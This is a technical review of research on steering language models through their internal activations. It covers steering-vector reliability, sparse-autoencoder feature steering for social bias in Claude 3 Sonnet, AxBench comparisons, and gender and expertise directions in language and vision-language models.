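The two averages point in the same direction, so a researcher who looked only at the direction of s could not tell the datasets apart. But in the second dataset, most of each difference lies outside that direction. The second coordinate could represent the answer letter, with positive values when B matches the behaviour and negative values when A does. Balancing the letters removes this component from the average but leaves it in every pair. Braun argues that the letter bias found by Tan and colleagues is an instance of this more general problem.

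All four differences in the example have the same length, √10 or about 3.2, but the averages have lengths of 3 and 1, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Braun therefore also divided the average length of the differences by the length of s. This ratio cannot be less than 1, and it equals 1 only if all the differences point the same way. It was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable.

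If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, directional agreement would be exactly 1 divided by this ratio. The lengths did not vary much within datasets, so the ratios suggest an agreement of roughly 0.5 for the best behaviours and less than 0.25 for the worst. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so even where steering works well, the vector only roughly matches the difference for a typical pair.

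More training data would probably not help much. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 random pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. The average stabilises even though individual pairs still give different directions.

### Overlap between the two groups

The second predictor is **separability**, or how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues projected all the activations onto the line through the two group averages and computed the discriminability index:

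d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2]

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the two groups, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the projections within each group. The index measures the gap between the averages in units of the typical spread within a group.

Suppose the averages are 1 and −1. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, then d′ = 2/0.5 = 4. If both have a standard deviation of 2, then d′ = 1. If the projections are normally distributed, a cut halfway between the averages would misclassify about 2% of the activations in the first case and 31% in the second.

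Adding s moves the average negative activation to the average positive one, even if the two groups overlap. But if they overlap heavily, an activation's position along s is a poor indicator of which answer it represents, so moving it along s is less likely to change the answer. In the most steerable datasets, the two groups formed tight, fully separate clusters, whereas in the least steerable ones they overlapped.

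Directional agreement and separability both had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of anti-steerable inputs. With 36 datasets, however, a correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the usual 5% level, so a significant predictor may still be imprecise. The two predictors are also not independent evidence, because they correlate with each other and come from the same activations.

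Braun also trained linear probes to separate the groups. Along the probes' directions, the groups overlapped little or not at all, even for most of the behaviours that were hard to steer. This is only weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly in a direction that the mean difference misses, because Braun trained the probes on the same 1,000 activations that he then projected, and each activation has 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random. Showing that the behaviours are readable would require testing the probes on new activations.

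### Better agreement without better steering

Braun and colleagues tried to improve the vectors by changing the training prompts. Besides the pairs that differ only in the answer, they used instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, sets of five worked examples, and combinations of these. This gave seven kinds of prompt.

All seven kinds of prompt shifted the average in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. Depending on the kind of prompt, between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way. Even for the six most steerable behaviours, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs did so, and for the six least steerable, around half did.

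Vectors for the same behaviour were quite different when they came from different kinds of prompt, with cosines between them ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, which suggests that the difficulty of steering a behaviour depends more on how the model represents it than on the wording of the training examples.

This experiment also gives a reason not to infer reliable steering from directional agreement. Prompts with instructions or worked examples produced differences that agreed much more closely than those from the original pairs. When the prompt contained an instruction but no answer, ten pairs were generally enough to give almost the same vector as the full dataset. Steering did not become more reliable, probably because the same two instructions precede every question, so all the differences share whatever distinguishes the instructions,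 whether or not it affects the answer. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to these prompts, because the test questions had the format of the original pairs.

When the training pairs have the same format, directional agreement can therefore help to identify behaviours that will be hard to steer, but finding prompts that raise agreement is not enough to make a behaviour steerable. Braun acknowledges that the link between agreement and successful steering is a correlation, and that both may result from the model having a consistent linear representation of the behaviour. Where the model has no such representation, he expects that adding the same vector to every activation will be too simple, and that reliable control will need edits that depend on the activation.

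## Steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to bias

Unlike the steering vectors in the previous section, sparse autoencoder features do not require contrasting examples of each behaviour. Their labels come from the texts that activate them. If a feature's label also predicted the effect of steering with it, a developer could correct a bias by looking up the right feature and changing its strength.

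When Anthropic researchers amplified a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet talked about the bridge. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues measured whether the same approach works for social biases. Steering with two features reduced bias on a standard test, but some features that seemed to respond to warnings about a bias increased that bias, and some changed answers on other topics.

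### Features and tests

The researchers chose 29 of the millions of features an autoencoder had found in Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. Most had labels about age, gender, discrimination, politics or neutrality. The rest included features for agreement, refusal and Asian food. The researchers steered the model by adding a feature's direction multiplied by a steering factor between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary. They ran every test with every feature, so they could also see effects outside a feature's own topic.

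Two tests measured general ability: MMLU, the knowledge test from the previous section, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. Two sets of multiple-choice questions written by a language model covered opinions on abortion and immigration. The last test was the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which covers nine kinds of social bias.

A BBQ question offers two people from different groups as answers, along with "unknown". In ambiguous questions, the text doesn't settle the matter. For example, it might mention an older and a younger man who tried a new app, then ask who found it difficult. The right answer is "unknown". In the other questions, the text gives the answer. The bias score is

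bias = 2 × (answers that match the stereotype / answers other than "unknown") − 1

A score of 0 means no overall lean toward or against the stereotype, and 1 means the model always chose the stereotype. For ambiguous questions, the score is then multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 20 of 100 ambiguous questions and chooses the stereotype in 60 of the other 80. The formula gives 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and multiplying by 0.8, the share of wrong answers, gives 0.4.

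### The usable range

Accuracy on MMLU was highest with steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside this range. To the researchers' surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features. PubMedQA gave a similar result.

*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) shows how steering at higher factors changes the text. The prompt asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", and the researchers steered with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered six completions, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he". At a factor of 5, it gave one completion with "she" and explained that nursing has historically been female-dominated. At 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

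### Effects on bias and political answers

The table shows how much the results changed as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | Up 13% |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50 points |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6 points |
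| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | Changed by 3.9 points |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | Down 47 points |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | Down 25 points |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | Up 18 points |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | Up 24 points |

The researchers report all these changes in per cent. For the political answers, they evidently mean percentage points, since they call a drop from 25% to nearly 0% a 25% drop. For the bias scores, they could mean either percentage points or relative changes.

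Some labels predicted the effect well. Turning up the anti-abortion feature made the model choose anti-abortion answers more often, and turning up the left-wing feature made it choose them less often. But turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature increased gender bias, the opposite of what a developer might expect from the label. The researchers suggest that the feature made the model overemphasise gender in its answers. They also point out that the label describes the topic of the texts that activate the feature, not whether the feature increases or decreases bias. Steering in the negative direction would lower the bias score, so the feature gives some control, but a developer has to test which direction reduces bias.

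The same feature had an off-target effect on age bias, although it doesn't necessarily respond to texts about age. The anti-abortion feature affected immigration answers over five times as much as the immigration feature did. The researchers suggest that the model may connect the concepts behind the two features. The immigration feature's label, which refers to immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers, is also narrower than the test.

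Turning up the political neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the researchers interpret as neutral. A model that chose between two answers at random would also score 50%, so this result alone doesn't show whether the steered model was balanced or was answering without regard to the question.

### Two features that reduced bias

The features labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" and "neutrality and impartiality" gave the best results. Turning up either one tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, with the largest reductions for age, disability and physical appearance. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 lowered the overall score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%.

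The multiple-perspectives feature left accuracy on BBQ unchanged, while the neutrality feature lowered it slightly, perhaps by making the model answer "unknown" more often. This would lower the bias score on ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, but cause errors on questions that the text does answer.

The researchers chose these two features after seeing the results for all 29, so the size of the improvement may be partly due to chance, though it appeared across nine categories. The result also suggests that steering a general feature can reduce a bias more than steering a feature named after that bias.

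### Why the labels were a poor guide

Anthropic's researchers chose the features by the contexts in which they activate, not by their effects on the model's behaviour. They concluded that there is no inherent reason why the two should match.

A feature's label describes what the autoencoder's encoder detects. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, and the later layers determine how this affects the answers. The autoencoder's training does not take those answers into account, so a feature can accurately detect discussions about gender bias and still have an unexpected effect on the answers.

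The experiment has several limits:

- Multiple-choice questions capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour.
- The researchers estimated probabilities from ten sampled answers per question, which added noise. Reading the probabilities directly from the model would have been more precise but needed more engineering.
- They steered the whole prompt, including the user's question, so the edit may have changed how the model understood the question as well as how it answered.
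- They added a constant whether or not a feature was already active, which could produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. They suggest trying edits that rescale active features, remove a direction, or apply only when another feature is active.

### Prompts had off-target effects too

The researchers also tried to influence the model with prompts. They wrote five for each topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and measured the answers on both topics. Durmus gives these percentages of conservative answers:

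| Position in the prompt | Abortion prompt: abortion answers | Abortion prompt: immigration answers | Immigration prompt: immigration answers | Immigration prompt: abortion answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 13.1 | 40.9 | 6.4 | 38.7 |
| Generally liberal | 12.8 | 16.3 | 4.3 | 29.6 |
| Mixed | 46.5 | 34.2 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| Generally conservative | 83.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Strongly conservative | 68.1 | 48.5 | 55.2 | 51.0 |

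Switching from the "generally liberal" to the "generally conservative" abortion prompt raised anti-abortion answers by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35, so the side effect was half the size of the main effect. Steering with the anti-abortion feature produced a side effect 43% the size of the main effect (21.6 against 50 points), so the prompts were no more specific on this comparison. Between the two strong prompts, however, the side effect was only 14% of the main effect. The researchers call prompting and feature steering comparable but stress that they ran only a few experiments.

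The prompts' side effects suggest that the link between abortion and immigration lies partly in the model and isn't just a fault of the feature. But prompts about immigration changed immigration answers by up to 51 points, whereas the feature labelled with immigration hardly changed them.

### AxBench: detecting a concept and steering with it

Anthropic did not compare its features with steering vectors built from labelled examples. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on two layers each of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the automatically written labels of public sparse autoencoder features. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 72 training responses that included each concept, and collected 72 ordinary responses from the model they planned to steer.

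They scored detection and steering separately. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The texts without the concept included difficult examples that used related words in a different sense.

For steering, the model had to bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

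score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but a fluent answer that strongly expresses the concept scores 0 if it ignores the instruction. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of additional weights, and LoReFT does so by training a small edit to the activations. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering.

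| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the most effective way to steer the models, followed by fine-tuning. Mean differences worked better than sparse autoencoder features, but both were far behind prompting and fine-tuning. The gap was widest on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07.

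Directions that detected a concept well did not always steer the model well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder features. When Wu and colleagues replaced each labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept in the training data, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. These results support Anthropic's diagnosis on a much larger set of concepts and show that more accurate labels of what features detect aren't always enough to improve steering.

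Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. The task also suits prompting, because the models had been trained to follow instructions and the prompt told them to mention the concept. Adding a concept to an answer also differs from removing a bias.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

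*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that the autoencoders' poor results came partly from using the wrong features. It distinguishes input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely.

To find out which words a feature should promote, they multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token. They kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Next, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly increased the feature. Of the 20 tokens, they took the one that the model now ranked highest, and computed

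P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. It is high if steering makes the model likely to produce one of the expected words.

One feature in layer 8 of the smaller Gemma model responded to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no meaningful effect on the text, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it led the model to continue "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Input features were most common in the early layers and output features in the late ones, and few features were both.

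Arad and colleagues tested steering on AxBench's concepts using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. For the larger model, the average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. However, their own runs without the filter also scored higher than the original study, at 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Compared with those runs, the filter raised the scores by 86% and 21%.

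The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. The filter doesn't help a developer who needs one of the missing concepts. The output score depends on particular words, so it can't directly predict whether a feature will change something like age bias, which affects who the model picks.

Jørgensen and Hansen, whose relabelled features came close to LoRA's original score, used the output score to help select features. Performance fell only modestly without it, so most of the improvement in their experiments came from better matches between features and topics. They too kept only the best matches, up to 50 for each forum, and set the strength separately for each one. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for products.

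Features chosen by their correlation with test results can have even less informative labels. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, *CorrSteer* (2025) lists the feature that correlated most strongly with results on the BBQ questions whose text gives the answer. The labels include programming, school administration and project management. The correlations in layers 1 to 13 were only 0.08 to 0.17, and each was the highest among thousands of features, so some may be due to chance.

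### Predicting the effect from gradients

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that correlations and similar scores do not in general determine what an edit will do, even with unlimited data. Running a model on ordinary texts shows how its output varies across the activations those texts produce, but steering can move an activation in a direction in which those activations never vary. Two models could therefore behave identically on every text and respond differently to the same edit.

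For a model whose weights are available, one can measure the missing information. The gradient ∇F gives the rate at which an output F, such as the log-probability of an answer, changes with each coordinate of the activation. If an edit changes the activation by Δ, its estimated effect is

effect ≈ average of Δ · ∇F over the prompts

This takes one backward pass through the network per prompt, the same calculation that training uses. SHIFT estimated the effects of its features in a similar way.

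In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature ranked first by an activation-based importance score barely changed this probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was a quarter of the size. The gradients predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but they also tested the method on four pairs of models and autoencoders. Among features that had some effect when switched off, the gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

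The probe scores below 50%, probably because it often predicts no change. It reads only the last token, so it predicts no effect from switching off a feature that was active only earlier in the text. The gradient estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate, so it becomes less accurate as the edit gets larger. It also requires the developer to define the output in advance, so it can reveal an off-target effect on age bias only if the developer thinks to measure age bias.

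### The comparison in 2026

Newer methods have overtaken prompting on AxBench's own steering score, though they are no longer simple directions taken from an autoencoder or a mean difference. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from the fact that a prompt also changes a model's activations. They subtracted the activations without the steering prompt from those with it and found that the prompt changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Ordinary steering changes them all equally. Their method learns a direction z and a strength that depends on the activation v:

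v′ = v + α × max(0, v · w + b) × z

The vector w and the number b act as a small probe that determines how strongly to steer each token. The best version applies the edit at every layer and is trained to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt would cause. It scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The scores improved because the answers included the concept more clearly, but on the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

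Fine-tuning scores have improved too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the smaller model, compared with the roughly 0.64 that Wu and colleagues measured. The training settings were selected using the steering score, which may have raised the result slightly, but Wu and colleagues probably underestimated what fine-tuning could do.

These scores cover only three properties of the answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured 11 kinds of side effect, including changes in BBQ bias scores, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. No activation steering method made the models express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects on average. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, for example, worsened the 11 measures by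 an average of 11–12% of their possible range.

The conclusion doesn't depend on giving all the side effects equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99% of them no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore reach a different conclusion.

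The next table shows part of the trade-off on the smaller model, for 50 concepts and instructions in English. All three ratings run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

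The learned edit has a stronger effect than prompting but greater drawbacks, and its strength can be adjusted. The mean difference did worse than prompting on all three measures. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, most methods kept their effect on the concept, but relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

These ratings come from GPT-4o-mini, the judge that AxBench also used. In an earlier check with five people, its ratings correlated with theirs (0.58) about as well as theirs did with each other's (0.57). Even so, small differences between methods may not mean much.

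Yang and colleagues also found that weakly steering the smaller model towards certain concepts raised its accuracy on MMLU, an unrelated test. Steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or lowered accuracy below the baseline. If the side effects were only general damage, both directions should have lowered accuracy, so the effects depend partly on the concept being steered. This was also true in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the anti-abortion feature shifted answers about immigration at strengths that left general knowledge largely intact.

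## Gender and profession directions in language models

The 2016 gender direction in word embeddings ranked occupations by stereotype, but removing it left most of the stereotypes in place. Models that write text make similar associations. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gave nine models a sentence that sets a scene and asked for the likely gender of the person in it. They answered "female" 14.2% of the time with a control sentence and 34.8% when the scene contained something associated with women, even if the person had nothing to do with it.

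Language models also have gender directions. These directions predict which gender a model will favour, and editing them changes its answers. It is harder to tell whether an edit has corrected a bias, because that depends on where the edit leaves the activations and how researchers average the results over occupations.

### Which parts of a model carry the bias

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) compared the probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to "he" and "she" after prompts such as "The nurse said that". For this prompt, the probability was 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The researchers then reran the original prompt with individual neurons or attention heads set to the values they had taken in the prompt about the man. Relatively few of these components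 accounted for much of the effect, and larger models showed larger effects.

A profession's gender stereotype can also conflict with the pronoun given in the text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models on such texts. For example, a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", and the model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. The correct choice is "they", but a model would choose "she" if it repeated the latest pronoun and "he" if it followed the stereotype.

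For each of these three mechanisms, they searched for a subspace (a set of directions) that controls it. They tested each subspace by copying the part of an activation that lies in it from one text into another, then checking whether the pronoun changed as the mechanism predicts. They found such a subspace for every mechanism in all six models they searched, though some subspaces worked much more reliably than others.

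The subspace for repeating the latest pronoun was fairly distinct, but the subspaces for recalling the technician's stated pronoun and the stereotypical one overlapped. The researchers suggest that a model uses the same attention heads for both. In OLMo-2-1B, switching off the 11 most important of these heads cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, whereas switching off 11 random heads cut it by 7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the chosen heads had no more effect than switching off random ones. If the heads are shared, an edit that weakens the stereotype may also weaken the model's memory of who goes by which pronoun.

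Trinley and colleagues also combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula and compared its predictions with the pronoun probabilities of ten models. The similarity ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match, and they describe this as explaining 91–99.5% of the models' behaviour. But a formula with only the stereotype scores between 0.870 and 0.991, so a high score isn't strong evidence for all three mechanisms. Leaving out both the stereotype and the latest pronoun lowered the score most in nearly every model.

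### A gender direction without labelled examples

*Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) found gender directions in eight open models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. Its method uses the model's own predictions, whereas most methods need someone to sort the examples into two groups.

They gave each model sentences containing words with gendered associations and asked which gender each sentence described. For each prompt x, they computed the disparity score

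s = P(female words) − P(male words)

from the probabilities of the next token, where the female words include "she" and "woman". Prompts with a score above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 form the male group, and the rest are neutral.

Let h₀ be the average activation for the neutral prompts, taken at the last token. The female vector is a weighted average of the differences from it:

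v_F = Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s

The sums run over the female group. A prompt with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1, so the clearest cases influence the vector most. The male vector v_M uses the same formula on the male group. Cyberey and colleagues scaled both vectors to length 1 and subtracted the male vector from the female one. They did this at every layer and kept the one where the sign of the projection best matched the sign of s on new prompts. This avoids testing the edit at every layer.

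If v is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h + λ(h · v)v

With λ = −1, the edit is erasure, which moves strongly gendered inputs further than neutral ones. Cyberey and colleagues applied it to all tokens, but only at the chosen layer.

The table gives the root mean square of the disparity scores on new prompts. A value of 0 means the model always gave both genders the same probability.

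| Model | No edit | Ordinary mean difference removed | Weighted direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

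The weighted direction did better than the ordinary mean difference in six models, equally well in one and slightly worse in one. It worked well as a diagnostic in every model, with correlations between projection and disparity score of 0.85 to 0.98. The results only loosely support the paper's claim that this correlation is a good indicator of how well the edit will work. The correlation was 0.98 in both Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1, but the edit nearly eliminated the disparity in Mistral NeMo and only halved it in Llama 3.1.

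These scores also count some correct answers as bias. The researchers replaced explicitly gendered terms with neutral ones in only half of the sentences, and when a sentence is plainly about a woman, "female" is the right answer. A score of 0.02 therefore shows that the edit removed nearly all the gender information the model uses for this task, including information it should have used.

### Zero is not always neutral

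Cyberey and colleagues also report results for Qwen 1.8B on two tasks that come closer to measuring bias. In the first, the model fills a gap with a male, female or neutral pronoun, as in "The surgeon assured the patient that __ would do the best possible job". The direction from the first dataset still predicted the model's preference, with a correlation of 0.82. The edit worked less well, because answers that had leaned male before it still leaned too far male afterwards. Raising its strength to λ = −1.5 didn't help.

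The cause was a shift in the projections, which were positive for most of the gap-fill sentences, even those for which the model preferred a male pronoun. As an illustration, suppose the neutral point for this task is 3, a sentence about a surgeon has a projection of 1, and one about a nurse has a projection of 5. Erasure sets both projections to 0, so the two sentences match, but both are on the male side of neutral.

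The researchers corrected this by measuring each activation relative to the average over a third of the gap-fill examples. With λ = −1, the edit would then set both projections to 3, which is affine editing. With λ = −2, it would swap them, so that the surgeon's becomes 5 and the nurse's 1. The researchers observed a similar reversal in the model's answers at λ = −2. At λ = −1.5, more answers came close to neutral than without the correction. The correction requires examples from the task being edited, so a direction found on one dataset may need adjusting before it can correct the model's behaviour on another.

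The second task asks what a person with a given first name does at a workplace. The names are the only gendered words in the prompts, yet feminine names had positive projections, masculine names negative, and gender-neutral names were closest to zero. Before the edit, feminine and masculine names differed most for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. The edit, which again used a corrected neutral point, narrowed most of the gaps among the top ten titles. The model also gave "healthcare professional" relatively more often for masculine names.

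An edit can change a model's output without removing the gender information from its activations. Simai and colleagues edited the final activations of Llama 2 7B to make it prefer words of the other gender. Adding a steering vector worked in 92.6% of cases, but a new probe could then identify the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. This is probably because the edit pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so they traded places and ended up further apart. The researchers' own method, the encoder and decoder described earlier, changed the preference in 99.2% of cases and lowered the probe's accuracy to 63.3%. It also lowered a probe's accuracy on professions from 56.2% to 49.5%.

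### A gender direction from words applied to images

Vision-language models turn each patch of an image into a vector, which passes through the same layers as the vectors for words. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four such models on pictures of people at work whose gender cannot be seen.

When asked to describe the picture, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. When they had to guess "male" or "female", they mostly chose "male", even for occupations dominated by women. In the United States, 92% of hairdressers are women, but the models guessed "male" for 88–97% of the pictures of hairdressers.

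To see what the models represented internally, the researchers projected each patch's activation into the space of the model's text embeddings and found the 20 nearest words in a list of gendered terms. For florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers, the patches leaned female in the middle layers, although the models' guesses were mostly male. This female signal faded towards the last layer, while the male signal for occupations such as firefighter did not.

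Two experiments tested whether the signal in the middle layers affects the answer. The first used a direction computed only from words, by subtracting the average embedding of male terms from the average for female terms. The researchers removed this direction from the image patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B and asked the model to guess again, using 20 pictures for each occupation.

| Occupation | "Female" before removal | "Female" after removal |
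|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

A direction taken from word embeddings changed the model's answers about images. The samples are small, and the change for librarians amounts to two pictures. The experiment also did not include a comparison with removing a random direction.

The second experiment had that comparison but used a different direction, the average activation for pictures of visibly female people minus the average for visibly male people. The researchers added it in the middle layers for three occupations for which the model had mostly guessed "male". As they increased the strength, "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%. In another model, LLaVA, they reached about 97% before stronger edits damaged the output. Adding a random vector of the same length changed the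 answers by only a few points, so the effect came from the specific direction rather than from disturbing the activations.

Neither edit made the model fairer, and the researchers don't claim that it did. Removing the gender direction made "male" answers more common for every occupation in the table except firefighter, where they were already at 100%. For librarians, this moved the model away from an even split. This model seems to default to "male" when the gender signal is removed. Adding the female direction at full strength makes "female" the default instead.

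### A direction for expertise

A model may also represent how competent a person seems. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such a representation in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They wrote one set of sentences in which a user sounds like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in which the user sounds like a novice. None of the sentences mentions a profession. To compute the expertise vector e, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence and took the mean difference between the two sets.

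A prompt's expertise score is the projection of its last token's activation onto the expertise direction. A comparison of occupations used 100 questions from each of 20 professions, adding a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a developer." In nearly all the professions, the score was higher when the user's job matched the question than when the job was in an unrelated field. The direction therefore responds to relevant experience, even though the sentences used to compute it name no job.

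To check that the direction affects behaviour, they added multiples of e at a middle layer and measured the reading level of the answers. They averaged two standard formulas. One of them, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result is about 8 for text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, and about 12 for text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word. The other formula, the Dale–Chall score, depends on sentence length and the share of words that most ten-year-olds would not know.

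Adding the vector made the answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier to read. The size of the effect varied between occupations. A model therefore seems to write more complex answers when it represents the user as an expert.

The same vector affected decisions about 444 versions of CVs for an IT job. The table gives the share of candidates the model would hire.

| Model | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
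|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

In the Gemma models, accepted candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than rejected ones. In Llama, rejected candidates had slightly higher scores, even though adding the vector made the model accept more candidates. The direction therefore gives some control over Llama's decisions but can't be used to predict them.

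The vector may also represent something broader than expertise. Fuentes and Mueller built similar vectors for qualities such as leadership, motivation and collaboration, and most pointed in much the same direction. Subtracting the collaboration vector lowered Llama's hiring rate from 95.3% to 85.4%, and adding it raised the rate to 100%.

### Expertise scores and demographic groups

To test for bias, Fuentes and Mueller changed only the user's description, for example from "I'm a man" to "I'm a woman". They count it as bias if gender, race or income changes the expertise score or the reading level, since none of these determines what a person knows about their job. Education and whether the user is a child or an adult are legitimate influences. As expected, adults scored higher than children in all three models, and college graduates scored higher than people without a degree in two of them.

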